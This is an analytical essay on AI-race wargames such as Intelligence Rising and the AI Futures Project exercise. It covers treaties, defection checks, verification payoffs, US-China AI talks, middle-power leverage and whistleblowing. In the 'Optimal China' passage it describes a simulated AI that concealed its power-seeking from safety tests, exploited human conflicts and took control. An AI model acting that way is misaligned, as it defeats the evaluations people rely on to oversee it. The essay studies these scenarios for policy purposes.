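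Players agreed to slow down or to develop radically transformative AI jointly in only a few of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count the two together, so it's unclear which was rarer. They report that pausing before the final stage often led to better outcomes because it left time to check that the AI was safe, although they suspect that such caution is less realistic. Their own rulings contributed to the better outcomes, since even when everyone kept to an agreement, a facilitator usually rolled dice to determine how the game ended, and presumably gave better odds to players who had spent longer on safety.

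### The defection check

Defection means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it. Under an optional rule in Intelligence Rising, once the teams have signed a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each of them whether it will comply or try to defect. The more effort the parties have put into verifying that everyone complies, the harder the facilitator makes it to cheat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least one party usually defects and that the defector has substantial research capacity. In one of their examples, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI until all the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret.

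A treaty with four parties would often have at least one defector even if each team were fairly reliable. If each complied 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would comply in only 41% of games. Defection threatens a pause more than a joint safety project, because one well-resourced defector can undo a pause, while a team that contributes no safety research leaves the others' research intact.

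The check may also cause some of the defections it records, because the facilitator privately offers the option to cheat even to players who had never considered it. At that moment, players in a free-form game are choosing between two options, much like players in the two-state race. A fairer test would be to wait and see whether players propose cheating themselves. The published study doesn't separate defections that players proposed from those that the facilitator prompted.

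The payoffs from the two-state race show how much verification an agreement needs. Suppose verification catches a defector with probability d, early enough for the other state to start racing again, so that both get 2. If A is sure B will comply, A gets 3 by complying and 4(1 − d) + 2d, or 4 − 2d, by defecting, so complying is better if d is above one half.

Now suppose A thinks B will defect with probability q. Complying gives A an expected payoff of 3(1 − q) + q(1 + d), and defecting gives (1 − q)(4 − 2d) + 2q. Complying is better only if

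d > 1/(2 − q).

If A thinks B has a 50% chance of defecting, verification has to catch two out of three defectors. If A is certain that B will defect, even perfect verification only makes A indifferent. Inspections that are good enough for states that trust each other may therefore be useless when trust is low.

This fits the facilitators' advice, which is to start early, build trust over years and then sign a treaty with rigorous verification. Most players who negotiated began much later. Races often led to talks in the final turn, which usually failed for lack of time, and teams often broke the hasty agreements that did result. The facilitators also found that when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, other states could usually no longer rely on American commitments. Elections came every second turn, so anyone negotiating over several turns had to expect at least one.

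### Guarantees for whoever loses the race

A state that is behind has reason to fear even a safe AI if its rival controls it. In the games, the winner's AI spread Chinese values if the winner was Chinese and Western values if it was American. Gruetzemacher and colleagues frequently saw careful safety work wasted because the state that was behind started a conflict rather than accept its rival's permanent dominance.

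The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that protects each state's autonomy, whichever side wins the race. Democratic and non-democratic governments would each have to accept that the other system will continue indefinitely. The facilitators say they are now more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such an agreement is in place, because the West would be far better off losing the race but keeping its autonomy than suffering a global catastrophe.

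In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a credible guarantee of this kind would lower enmity because it makes losing less bad. When two teams each know only their own capability and µ = 2, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 33% to 19%.

The guarantee is hard to make credible because the winner has to honour it when it no longer needs anything from the loser. Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagine China promising that, if it develops radically transformative AI first, Western states may still develop their own. China could break that promise once it had won, so they suggest building the restraint into the AI systems themselves, with outside oversight during development to confirm that it is there. But then each state has to let its rival examine its most sensitive technology, which is much of what makes a joint project hard.

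The parties would also have to agree on what autonomy means. If China didn't let the West build its own systems, Western states might have to use Chinese ones, which could come with Chinese censorship rules. Territorial disputes, such as the one over Taiwan, would remain. The facilitators' belief that guarantees are often necessary seems reasonable, but it is based on their impressions of the games, and the study doesn't report how many games included such a guarantee.

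### An agreement that took six years

In one online game, the American team got most capabilities research (research that makes AI more powerful) halted. Gruetzemacher facilitated the game, with two people playing the United States and one each playing China, Tencent and Alphabet. Gruetzemacher and the players later wrote an account of the game, which is far more detailed than the study of the 43 games is about any single session.

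The Americans first proposed a pledge to put all safety results in the public domain, then sought a pause. Under the "Singapore Agreement", which players named after the voice channel where they negotiated, the United States would police Alphabet's capabilities research and China would police Tencent's. The effort took six game years, or about three turns. It also helped calm a naval clash near Taiwan, since the talks could not continue without peace.

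Gruetzemacher identified three weaknesses in the early agreement. It had no arbiter, it gave governments no assurance of oversight, and it didn't bind AI companies that no player controlled. The Americans had expected the agreement to freeze the competition. They realized only after signing that companies such as OpenAI, which the facilitator controlled, would keep advancing. Alphabet and Tencent then used actions to press other companies to stop, but some continued.

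The agreement also left out hacking. An early draft required China to sign a no-hacking pledge and give up a point of cyber power. China's player omitted that line from the revised draft, and an American player who was short of time signed without noticing. China had been secretly investing in cyber power since the first turn.

That omission helped end the agreement. China's lead in cyber power grew until China was close to winning the game outright, so the American team told Alphabet it would ignore any research Alphabet did on autonomous cyber weapons. Alphabet used the opening to research human-level decision-making, a step towards artificial general intelligence. Its player feared that a company outside the agreement would get there first, and reasoned that Alphabet had the most talent and had done the most safety research. The player wanted to keep the work secret but didn't understand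 how secret actions worked, so everybody saw it.

In one game, China attacked Alphabet, which then tried and failed to finish an AI system. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but a coalition led by China still gained a decisive advantage through cyber power. China chose to build a broad collection of AI services and spent years validating it before full deployment. A final roll of a ten-sided die determined that the collection was safe. The game ended with communist rule led by China and the United States close to collapse.

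The Americans had sponsored the agreement and were the first to weaken it. They still wanted restraint, but they feared losing a contest the agreement didn't cover. The rules made that fear worse than necessary, because a team could win on cyber power alone and teams couldn't win together. One of the American players later wished for a version with a shared victory, and regretted not seeing in time that another team's win was better than everybody losing. Real governments have no printed win conditions, but they also compete in several fields at once, so a treaty that restrains them in one can make them more anxious about the others.

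China's conduct in the exercise is weaker evidence of how the real China would act, because its player asked for the role to outmanoeuvre the others. The player had played before and expected them to be kind people who cared about AI safety.

Alphabet's breach is also one of the few documented moves that surprised a facilitator. Gruetzemacher wrote that he should have rolled dice to decide whether Alphabet could keep its research secret, and would have if the move hadn't caught him off guard. The idea of cheating can't have been new to him, but he seems not to have expected Alphabet to do it openly, which he also thought less realistic.

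### "Plan A" and "Optimal China"

One participant in the AI Futures Project's exercise played in two runs that differed mainly in which government took the danger of AI seriously. In the first, which resembled a scenario called "Plan A", the American leadership was much more worried, and more competent, than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

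In the second run, "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent government. It regarded both a catastrophe and American dominance of AI as unacceptable, while the other human players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts would. China couldn't get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

The participant attributed the difference to what each government could expect without a deal. The United States was ahead in computing power and had more international influence. In "Plan A", without a deal, it could race and would probably win, at some risk that AI would take control. China's prospects without a deal were much worse, so it would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to back a counterproposal. In "Optimal China", the United States had the same lead and didn't care about the risk, so China had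 nothing to offer it.

Suppose, for illustration, that both governments see a 20% chance that a race would end with AI taking control from everyone, and that the United States would have a 90% chance of winning if that didn't happen. Racing then gives the United States an expected 72% of the future (0.9 × 0.8) and China 8% (0.1 × 0.8). If a pause removes the danger, both gain from any deal that gives the United States between 72% and 92% and China the rest.

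If American leaders see no danger, they value racing at 0.9 and won't accept less. China still values racing at 0.08, which leaves only 2% of the future to bargain over. Even that disappears if China refuses to live under American dominance. China's fear reduces the share it will accept but doesn't change how much American leaders require.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that China could have been bolder. He agreed that its position was rough, but wanted to try again with a China that pushed harder for a deal from the start. To succeed, China would have to make racing look worse to the United States, either by persuading American leaders of the danger or by threatening to spoil their victory. It would also have to act quickly, because the run began only about nine months before superintelligence. Even missile strikes that destroyed data centres during the run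 didn't lead to a pause.

An unconcerned government was hard to persuade because the AI revealed little. It sought power within certain ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests mainly looked for blatant misconduct, so they missed this and produced no alarming results. Meanwhile, important people had come to rely on AI advisers, and the AIs exploited conflicts between humans for their own ends.

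Two runs are too few to show why one produced a pause and the other didn't. The AI's values were drawn at random, and the players may have differed in skill. The "Plan A" run also assumed the hardest part, an American leadership that wanted to stop while it was winning, so it is better evidence that a pause would be valuable than that one could be arranged. "Optimal China" is more informative about bargaining, because China had strong reasons to seek a pause and still couldn't find terms that the side in the lead would accept.

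### Proposals for a joint project

Published proposals for building advanced AI together often give few details about how the partners would do it. Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging rival groups into joint projects, which in their model makes a race safer mainly by reducing the number of teams. If no team knows its capability, and µ and enmity are both 1, merging two of five teams lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to 75%. Merging all five eliminates the risk, because a team without rivals has no reason to skip precautions and the model assumes that full precautions always work.

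Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a joint AI project between countries, like the Large Hadron Collider or the International Space Station. They think that without such a project, the theft of an AI system or its key methods is among the most likely triggers for war late in a race. States that already share a system would have less reason to steal it.

A merger of companies within one country could leave the rivalry between states unchanged, so the international project addresses the more dangerous division. It is also much harder to set up. Physicists at the collider publish their findings, and reading them first gives no member a military advantage. Partners in an AI project, by contrast, would need to agree on who may use the system and who can stop its deployment. They would also have to close their national projects, or at least keep them well behind. A state that joined while secretly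 continuing its own work would be defecting, as it would from a pause, possibly with the benefit of what it had learned from its partners.

### The US-China AI dialogue

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the real US and Chinese governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their talks concern neither a pause nor a joint project. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, but the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, had chaired a first round of talks that month, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

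The channel is meant for cases where one country might mistake an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would reassure the other if AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure without anyone ordering it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

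Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a similar agenda for the November round. The governments would define what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report and how quickly. They would also decide what happens to a party that fails to report, which would amount to a small verification regime.

Some of the agenda resembles the sharing of safety research. Before the November meetings, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Common requirements would fall somewhere between sharing research and agreeing to pause, because they could slow a careless developer without stopping a careful one.

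Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. The governments left this out of their written statements (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In Intelligence Rising, a facilitator running the defection check would make such a promise very easy to break.

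The American position looks more like "Optimal China" than "Plan A". In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that people had to watch it, and Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in that lead makes him more comfortable holding talks. This fits the bargaining in the exercise, because the leader risks very little by talking but could lose its lead by pausing. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees a further obstacle, which is that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. He suspects that September's modest results are near the limit of what the relationship allows.

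The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN. It isn't clear whether they held it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times.

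## Coalitions of middle powers

The American and Chinese governments can negotiate without other countries, but their AI industries depend on other countries for chip-making equipment, electricity and customers. In principle, a group of middle powers could use that dependence to slow the race or obtain a share of the technology. The exercises offer little support for this idea, although the best-documented ones have hardly tested it.

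### Minor teams in Intelligence Rising

Early versions of Intelligence Rising included some teams that had neither AI research capacity nor authority over it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report in a footnote that these minor teams had few actions open to them and little effect on the game. The later, four-team design has no such teams, probably for this reason, though they don't say so outright. They also think a larger game with many more actors would be prudent, so they don't seem to regard the exclusion of minor teams as settled.

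The footnote doesn't name the minor teams, which makes the result hard to interpret. A state with no relevant industry would be a very different test from Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Players in the four-team version often fight over those factories, but Taiwan has no team. If China blockades the island or the United States offers it a deal, the facilitator has to decide how Taiwan responds, so Taiwan can't refuse an offer, demand better terms or look for allies unless the facilitator thinks of it.

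Under the printed rules, a minor team would also have little to do. A middle power without research capacity can't win by building a transformative technology, and it is unlikely to get far enough ahead of the United States and China on any score to win that way. Its best result is that nobody loses, so its players have a reason to cooperate but no victory of their own to pursue.

Extra teams also take up time. Going from four teams to eight raises the number of possible pairs for private talks from six to 28. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a game already takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated version, and quotes Gruetzemacher saying that attempts to make it even shorter haven't worked. For larger groups, the organisers can add Google or another technology company, according to Axios. A new company brings research capacity, so it fits the rules more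 easily than a new state would.

### The problem of the missing seats

An exercise with no teams for middle powers can't show what middle powers would do. Intelligence Rising's designers had some evidence for leaving them out, but it came from games in which facilitators decided what a minor team could achieve. If a facilitator believes that small states don't matter, those states' actions will tend to fail, and the games will seem to confirm the belief. Later games can't correct the mistake because they no longer include those teams.

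The trial is some evidence that minor teams couldn't upset the race. Players in those early games could attempt anything, and the facilitators would probably have remembered if a minor team had found a way. But the designers chose teams without authority over AI research, so the trial is weakest as evidence about states that control something the researchers need. It also doesn't show what several such states could do together.

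Fixing this would require both adding seats and giving the new teams something they could withhold under the rules. The mechanism for computing resources, which the designers added after players kept fighting over them, could serve this purpose. A Taiwanese team could cut off chips, and the facilitator could then reduce the research capacity of the teams that relied on them.

RAND's exercises about crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals humans in most or all domains, have a different limitation. In the runs that Predd and colleagues describe, the participants all play American officials in a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations for audiences that include international partners. A foreign official who plays an American role may know a great deal about how an ally would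 react, but is still deciding for the United States.

RAND's game Tsunami, described in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), is more relevant here. It is about how the development and deployment of AGI would affect relations between states, and it simulates the decisions of national leaders who have to bring AGI into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural challenges. The game covers more than coalitions of middle powers, but it includes the conditions in which they would form. A leader whose economy is losing jobs to foreign AI systems has a reason to look for partners, and a player with only a research budget would lack that reason.

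RAND distinguishes lessons about how nations might behave from lessons about the design of the game. Any test of a coalition needs the same distinction. An alliance might collapse because its members want different things, or because the rules give them no way to apply pressure, and only the first would be strong evidence about real states.

The AI Futures Project's exercise can include other states. In the "Optimal China" run, one player represented Europe, but the participant's account doesn't mention Europe doing anything that changed the outcome. This is only weak evidence that Europe had no influence, because the account is short and mostly about China and the AIs.

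### Brazil's refusal

The clearest case of a middle power turning down a coalition comes from the same participant's earlier run. The United States proposed a pause, but China wanted different terms and sought support from its economic partners. Brazil refused to back China's counterproposal because it was afraid to oppose the United States.

Brazil's fear made sense because a state that sided with China risked punishment from the country most likely to control the technology. If China obtained better terms alone, Brazil could also hope to benefit from them without having supported them.

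However, China was asking Brazil to side with one superpower against the other, not to join a group of middle powers with its own demands. Brazil might have been less inclined to refuse a large group. Suppose the United States can inflict 12 units of harm in total, divided equally among the states that oppose it, and each of those states would gain 2 units from the counterproposal. A state that opposes the United States alone loses 12 units and gains 2. With six opponents, each state gains as much as it loses, and with seven or more, each gains more than it loses.

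There are then two equilibria. If nobody else joins, staying out is best, and if enough others join, joining is best. Brazil's refusal would show only that the players were stuck in the first equilibrium, and a coalition would need some way for its members to commit at the same time. But this depends on the limit on American punishment. Washington can impose a tariff on twenty countries almost as easily as on one, and if each opponent suffers the full 12 units, a larger coalition doesn't protect its members. It could still help by retaliating, but its members would have to accept further losses for one another.

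It also isn't clear who decided for Brazil. The participant's list of players in the "Optimal China" run includes Europe but not Brazil. If Brazil had no player in the earlier run either, the refusal was a facilitator's ruling, and a player who cared about Brazil's interests might not have given in.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Chip production is the strongest source of leverage that middle powers have, and in the "Optimal China" run it unexpectedly gave Taiwan even more. Missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power, so each month of Taiwan's production became a larger share of what remained.

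Suppose the world's stock of AI chips equals 24 months of production, so one more month adds about 4%. If strikes destroy 80% of the stock, 4.8 months' worth remains, and another month adds about 21%. Taiwan produces as much as before, but its output is now five times as large relative to the remaining stock. The participant thought something similar could happen without a war, for example if a much more efficient kind of AI needed a new kind of chip.

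By the same arithmetic, an embargo works slowly when the existing stock of chips is intact. After a three-month embargo, the world would have 24 months' worth of chips instead of 27, or 11% fewer. Even after nine months, roughly the time between the start of that run and superintelligence, it would have only 27% fewer. An embargo on chip-making equipment would take even longer to have an effect, because factories can keep using the machines they have. A coalition that wants to use an embargo has to start early, when governments are least likely to see a reason for it.

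The Netherlands has the best-known lever of this kind. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. After pressure from Washington, the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. The Netherlands has therefore used its lever to help one of the two leaders in the AI race, without direction from a coalition. ASML's machines also contain important American technology, which gives Washington some control over where they go. Many of the other states that are important in chip production, including Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, rely on the United States for their security. They therefore have some of the strongest reasons not to harm an American project, although they could harm it the most.

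### Electricity and data centres

More countries can offer electricity than chip-making equipment. In *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda argue that where electricity is supplied will influence where companies develop AI, who owns it and who uses it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck by 2030. The Gulf states can offer cheap energy from fossil fuels, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that reduce the energy data centres need. Chatham House describes such advantages as bargaining chips. Japan has less energy to spare and is concentrating on using its existing infrastructure more efficiently through its Watt-Bit Collaboration scheme.

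Builders are already accepting some of these offers. By November 2025, a data centre was being built in Abu Dhabi as part of Stargate, a large construction programme led by OpenAI and its partners.

A single host country has limited leverage because a company can build elsewhere. If a developer spreads its computing power equally over ten countries, one country can remove only 10% of it, while six acting together could remove 60%. But the developer can offer any of the six better terms to leave the group, and the more effective the group is, the more the developer should be willing to offer. The hosts also compete for business, so Canada gains a customer when Sweden turns one away.

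Host countries also gain leverage after construction. Before a company builds, it can choose between countries, so they have to compete for it. Afterwards, the company can't move its buildings, and the host can threaten to cut off the power. That threat could get the host a better deal once, but it would also discourage other companies from building there.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats this kind of vulnerability as potentially useful. It discusses, with credit to the AI Futures Project, ways for middle powers to lock in a deal for access to frontier AI. A related idea is to put American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. This helps make the owner's promise of access credible, because a partner that loses access can retaliate. However, states outside the deal could also attack the data centres.

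Hosting data centres may bring little influence. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) predicts that countries with reliable energy, advanced manufacturing and welcoming regulation will become hubs for AI-intensive industries, but warns that many middle-income states could get stuck in lower-value roles. A state could supply land, water and power for a data centre and have no say over the AI that runs there. To gain leverage, it would have to negotiate for something besides rent and jobs, such as a guaranteed share of the computing power or the right to inspect.

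### Markets, votes and recognition

Most middle powers can't stop a company from training a model in California, but they can set conditions for selling it in their own markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so can't regulate a model when it is created. But its market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate.

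The European Union's AI Act uses market access in this way. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has duties under the act wherever it trained the model. A company can also stay out of the market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a multimodal model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. The main argument for regulating as a coalition is that a common rule across many markets would make staying out more expensive.

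Refusing a model also harms the state that refuses it. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a workshop by the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists as a risk the relative economic and military decline of nations that adopt AI too slowly or inadequately. Members of a market boycott would bring that decline on themselves. A threat to boycott might be believable for a chatbot, but much less so for a system that rivals are using to design weapons or run factories.

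Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that domestic regulation gives middle powers much leverage. As *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* summarizes his view, using it to constrain frontier development always had a marginal effect and is now counterproductive, and the urge for sovereignty could leave these states on a "permanent periphery". In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that middle powers misplay their position because they don't grasp how fast AI is advancing. But he lists coordination among them as one way to reduce the resulting volatility, along with fair rules for spreading the technology and strategic trades with the great AI powers. If he is right, an exercise in which well-informed players represent middle powers will show them acting sooner than real ones would.

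Votes are the easiest tool for a large coalition to use, but they put the least direct pressure on the leaders. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not sign, and the declaration placed no limit on their developers. Later that year, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. These bodies can't order a laboratory to stop work, but they can give smaller states better information and a regular place to meet, which coalition members need in order to act at the same time.

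States can also decline to recognize another party's treaty, standard or safety test as valid. This matters most when the two leaders have different rules and each wants others to adopt its own. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) examines South Korea, Singapore and India as swing states in this position and finds that they delay and hedge, align with different powers on different issues, and mediate between rival sets of norms. This lets them keep their freedom of action and can help competing systems of governance converge.

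These strategies work partly because swing states haven't committed themselves. Both superpowers have a reason to court India while its choice is open, and India would lose some of that attention if it joined a disciplined bloc. The states with the most to contribute to a coalition may therefore do better outside it. A state can keep its independence more easily as a mediator than as a bloc member. Singapore, for example, could host talks or propose a safety test acceptable to both superpowers without asking anyone to oppose either one.

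### Does the leader still need anyone?

All of these levers work only if the leader still needs something from other countries. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* questions whether it will. The paper predicts what superpowers and middle powers will do if they don't coordinate to prevent dangerous AI development, and it argues that the outcome depends overwhelmingly on access to AI capabilities. Once AI has automated most of the bottlenecks in AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader pulls further ahead until it can overpower everyone else.

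Suppose the leader's AI has a capability of 100 and a coalition's has 50. If both improve by 20% a year, the leader stays twice as capable. Now suppose each system's yearly percentage improvement is one fifth of its capability. In the first year, the leader improves by 20% to 120 and the coalition by 10% to 55. In the second year, the leader improves by 24% to about 149 and the coalition by 11% to about 61. Even if the coalition makes no mistakes, the leader is now 2.4 times as capable.

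This is a strong argument against a coalition that tries to catch up by building its own frontier AI. Forethought also advises against this, because catching up with the United States seems very hard. The argument is weaker against a coalition that controls an input to AI, because a better AI still needs chips and electricity. The leader's advantage grows only as long as the leader can obtain them or its AI can find substitutes.

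The two analyses also differ on what happens to the rest of the economy. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* predicts that middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage if large parts of their economies are automated by companies based in the superpowers. Forethought describes a more optimistic possibility, in which much of the gain goes to countries outside the United States. The producers of a general-purpose technology often capture only a small part of its benefits, and competition between AI companies selling similar products might lower prices. Most of the factories and other complementary resources are also outside the United States.

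Forethought's case depends on competition between developers and on middle powers' continued access to the best systems. A single company with a large lead could charge more, and a government that had taken over its developers could refuse to sell at all. Players in Intelligence Rising often move towards state control late in the game, which would remove much of the reason for optimism just when middle powers most needed access.

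### Joining a superpower or building leverage

Chatham House recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, ways for a country to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. These need not involve building everything at home. Middle powers could, for example, form alliances around shared interests and pool resources to gain collective leverage over the United States and China.

Another option is to commit fully to one superpower's ecosystem. According to Chatham House, the state gets guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs in return. It also avoids the expense of developing a speciality in the supply chain. A player representing a small state could make this move in one turn, whereas an alliance might take several turns to negotiate. But a state that has committed fully can no longer threaten to leave, so it has little protection if the superpower later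 demands more. Brazil made a mild version of this choice in the exercise. It avoided opposing the United States, though the participant doesn't mention any promise it received in return.

A state could also reduce how much access it needs. Chatham House suggests partnerships with developers such as Google DeepMind or DeepSeek on smaller, more efficient models. One method is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one and can make AI cheaper to run. But someone still has to supply the larger model, and the small one may not help much against the most advanced systems.

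Forethought recommends that middle powers build factories, robots, solar panels, batteries and semiconductors, which become more useful when combined with powerful AI. It also recommends that nuclear-armed middle powers keep the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. These measures are meant to give middle powers leverage later, when they try to ensure that a superintelligence, once developed, refuses to crush them.

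As with the guarantees between the United States and China, the middle powers could rely on that refusal only if they had inspected the AI system during development. They would have to win the right to inspect it while the developer still depended on their chips, electricity or factories. They would have very little time to do this in an exercise that begins nine months before superintelligence.

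## Leaks and appeals to third parties

Teams in Intelligence Rising can hide their research, as real developers can, so a middle power that wants to inspect another country's AI first has to know that the project exists. A player who can't stop a dangerous project may still be able to report it to someone with the power to stop it.

A deliberate leak gives outsiders private information they can act on. Regulators can demand documents, voters can turn against a government, and a rival can slow down, speed up or attack. None of this happens unless the outsiders believe the leak and have some power of their own.

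How much a report changes someone's beliefs depends heavily on who makes it. Suppose a regulator sees a 10% chance that a company is hiding a dangerous system. An employee who would lose her job by speaking might be 20 times as likely to speak if the claim is true as if it is false. Her report raises the regulator's estimate to 69%. A competitor gains from accusing the company either way, so it might be only 1.5 times as likely to do so if the claim is true. The same report from the competitor raises the estimate to 14%.

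A rival that has stolen documents can publish them as proof, but doing so admits the theft and leaves readers wondering what it left out. A government seeking support abroad often can't prove its claims without exposing its sources. In a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, Predd and colleagues found that players needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. Allies would presumably want to see some of the evidence.

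The content of a leak matters as much as its source. News that a system is dangerous may make other developers careful, but news of a rival's capabilities can raise the risk, as it sometimes does in *Racing to the Precipice*. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when all research is public, technology companies almost always race. In one of their examples, a published breakthrough lets several companies attempt radically transformative AI at once. Each company then rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to lead to a bad ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that three systems were all safe would be about 51%.

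### Leaks that players made

Detailed accounts of play describe very few improvised leaks, and no clear case of a player in an employee's role taking a secret to the press. In one Intelligence Rising example, the Chinese government bribes Chinese nationals at Western AI companies to disclose secret research. This is espionage, since the research reaches only the Chinese government and not regulators or voters.

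In most games, teams publicly condemned other teams' unethical behaviour while using underhand tactics in private. Some accusers may have relied on hacked information, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report what the accusations revealed.

Alphabet's accidental exposure of its own breach of the Singapore Agreement had the best-documented consequences of any disclosure. China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until Gruetzemacher said in a private call that other countries would condone military force. China then openly attacked Alphabet's headquarters. The player later wrote that the breach had given China moral grounds that America's partners would find hard to question. Within the United States, the breach set off protests and largely decided the presidential election.

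Exposure therefore made an open attack possible where China had planned a covert one. But no player represented America's partners or voters, and Gruetzemacher, as facilitator, supplied their reactions. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about public opinion than about what a player will risk once the facilitator has said that the public approves.

In the "Optimal China" run of the AI Futures Project's exercise, a whistleblower would have had little to reveal, because the American companies' safety tests had found nothing alarming. An alarming result could have helped China persuade American leaders to make a deal.

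The way roles are assigned also discourages leaks. In Intelligence Rising, two or three people play each company and plan together, so a player who leaked would be sabotaging their own team. Real developers have many more insiders. If each of 100 people who know a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With ten people it is about 10%, so a company can make a leak much less likely by telling fewer employees.

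Automation would shrink that circle further. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw to play a version of the AI Futures exercise about their own field. In the game, employees at a leading AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and at first the strike worked. But once American companies developed artificial general intelligence, the strikers became replaceable, and the US government ordered their dismissal. A whistleblower at that stage might still know something important, but threatening to resign would give them little leverage.

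The AI Futures Project's exercise seems better suited to employee leaks, because some versions have separate roles for a company's safety team and for the press. Players may well have leaked in sessions that nobody wrote up.

### Leaks supplied by the designers

The best-known leak connected with these exercises comes from the AI Futures Project's story *AI 2027* rather than from a player. In the story, AI companies tighten security and keep their best systems to themselves. Most governments, and even parts of the US government, don't know how far the technology has advanced until a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. Foreign governments then demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee to oversee the leading company.

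A group of forecasters chose the leak in *AI 2027* and everyone's response to it, so the story shows what they found plausible. The story also makes later games harder to interpret, because a player who goes to the press may have got the idea from reading it.

Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, a 2026 simulation based on the same story, comes closer to offering players a leak as a set option. Its five teams write up to three free-form actions per round, and one of the sample actions is to leak internal safety concerns to the *Washington Post* to prompt regulation. The rules also include an instruction for the safety-focused company to "make sure the world knows" if alignment breaks, meaning its AI no longer pursues the aims its developers intended.

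A team that took this advice would be following a suggestion, not inventing a strategy. Its leak would also differ somewhat from a whistleblower's, because each team represents a whole organisation. If the company's team leaks its own concerns, the company's leadership has decided to talk to the press. No player represents an employee who leaks against the leadership's wishes. No team represents a newspaper either, so no player can check the story or decline to print it. An AI game master processes the teams' actions and narrates what follows.

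### Employees who went public

Real AI companies offer clearer cases. In 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company and put equity they had already earned at risk. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, although he said the equity was most of his family's wealth. After the reports, OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms. Kokotajlo's refusal resembles the employee's report in the example above, since someone with no real concern would have had little reason to risk so much.

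In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who disclosed risks publicly after those channels had failed. SB 53, a 2025 California law, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within the company. It doesn't cover calls to a newspaper, so the whistleblower in *AI 2027* could not have relied on it.

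An open letter, such as "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026, can appeal to outsiders without revealing a secret. Readers learn who is worried, which is informative if the signatories know things they can't disclose, but a regulator may still have no document to act on. In the Singapore Agreement game, Alphabet and Tencent made a similar appeal when they pressed other companies to stop capabilities research.

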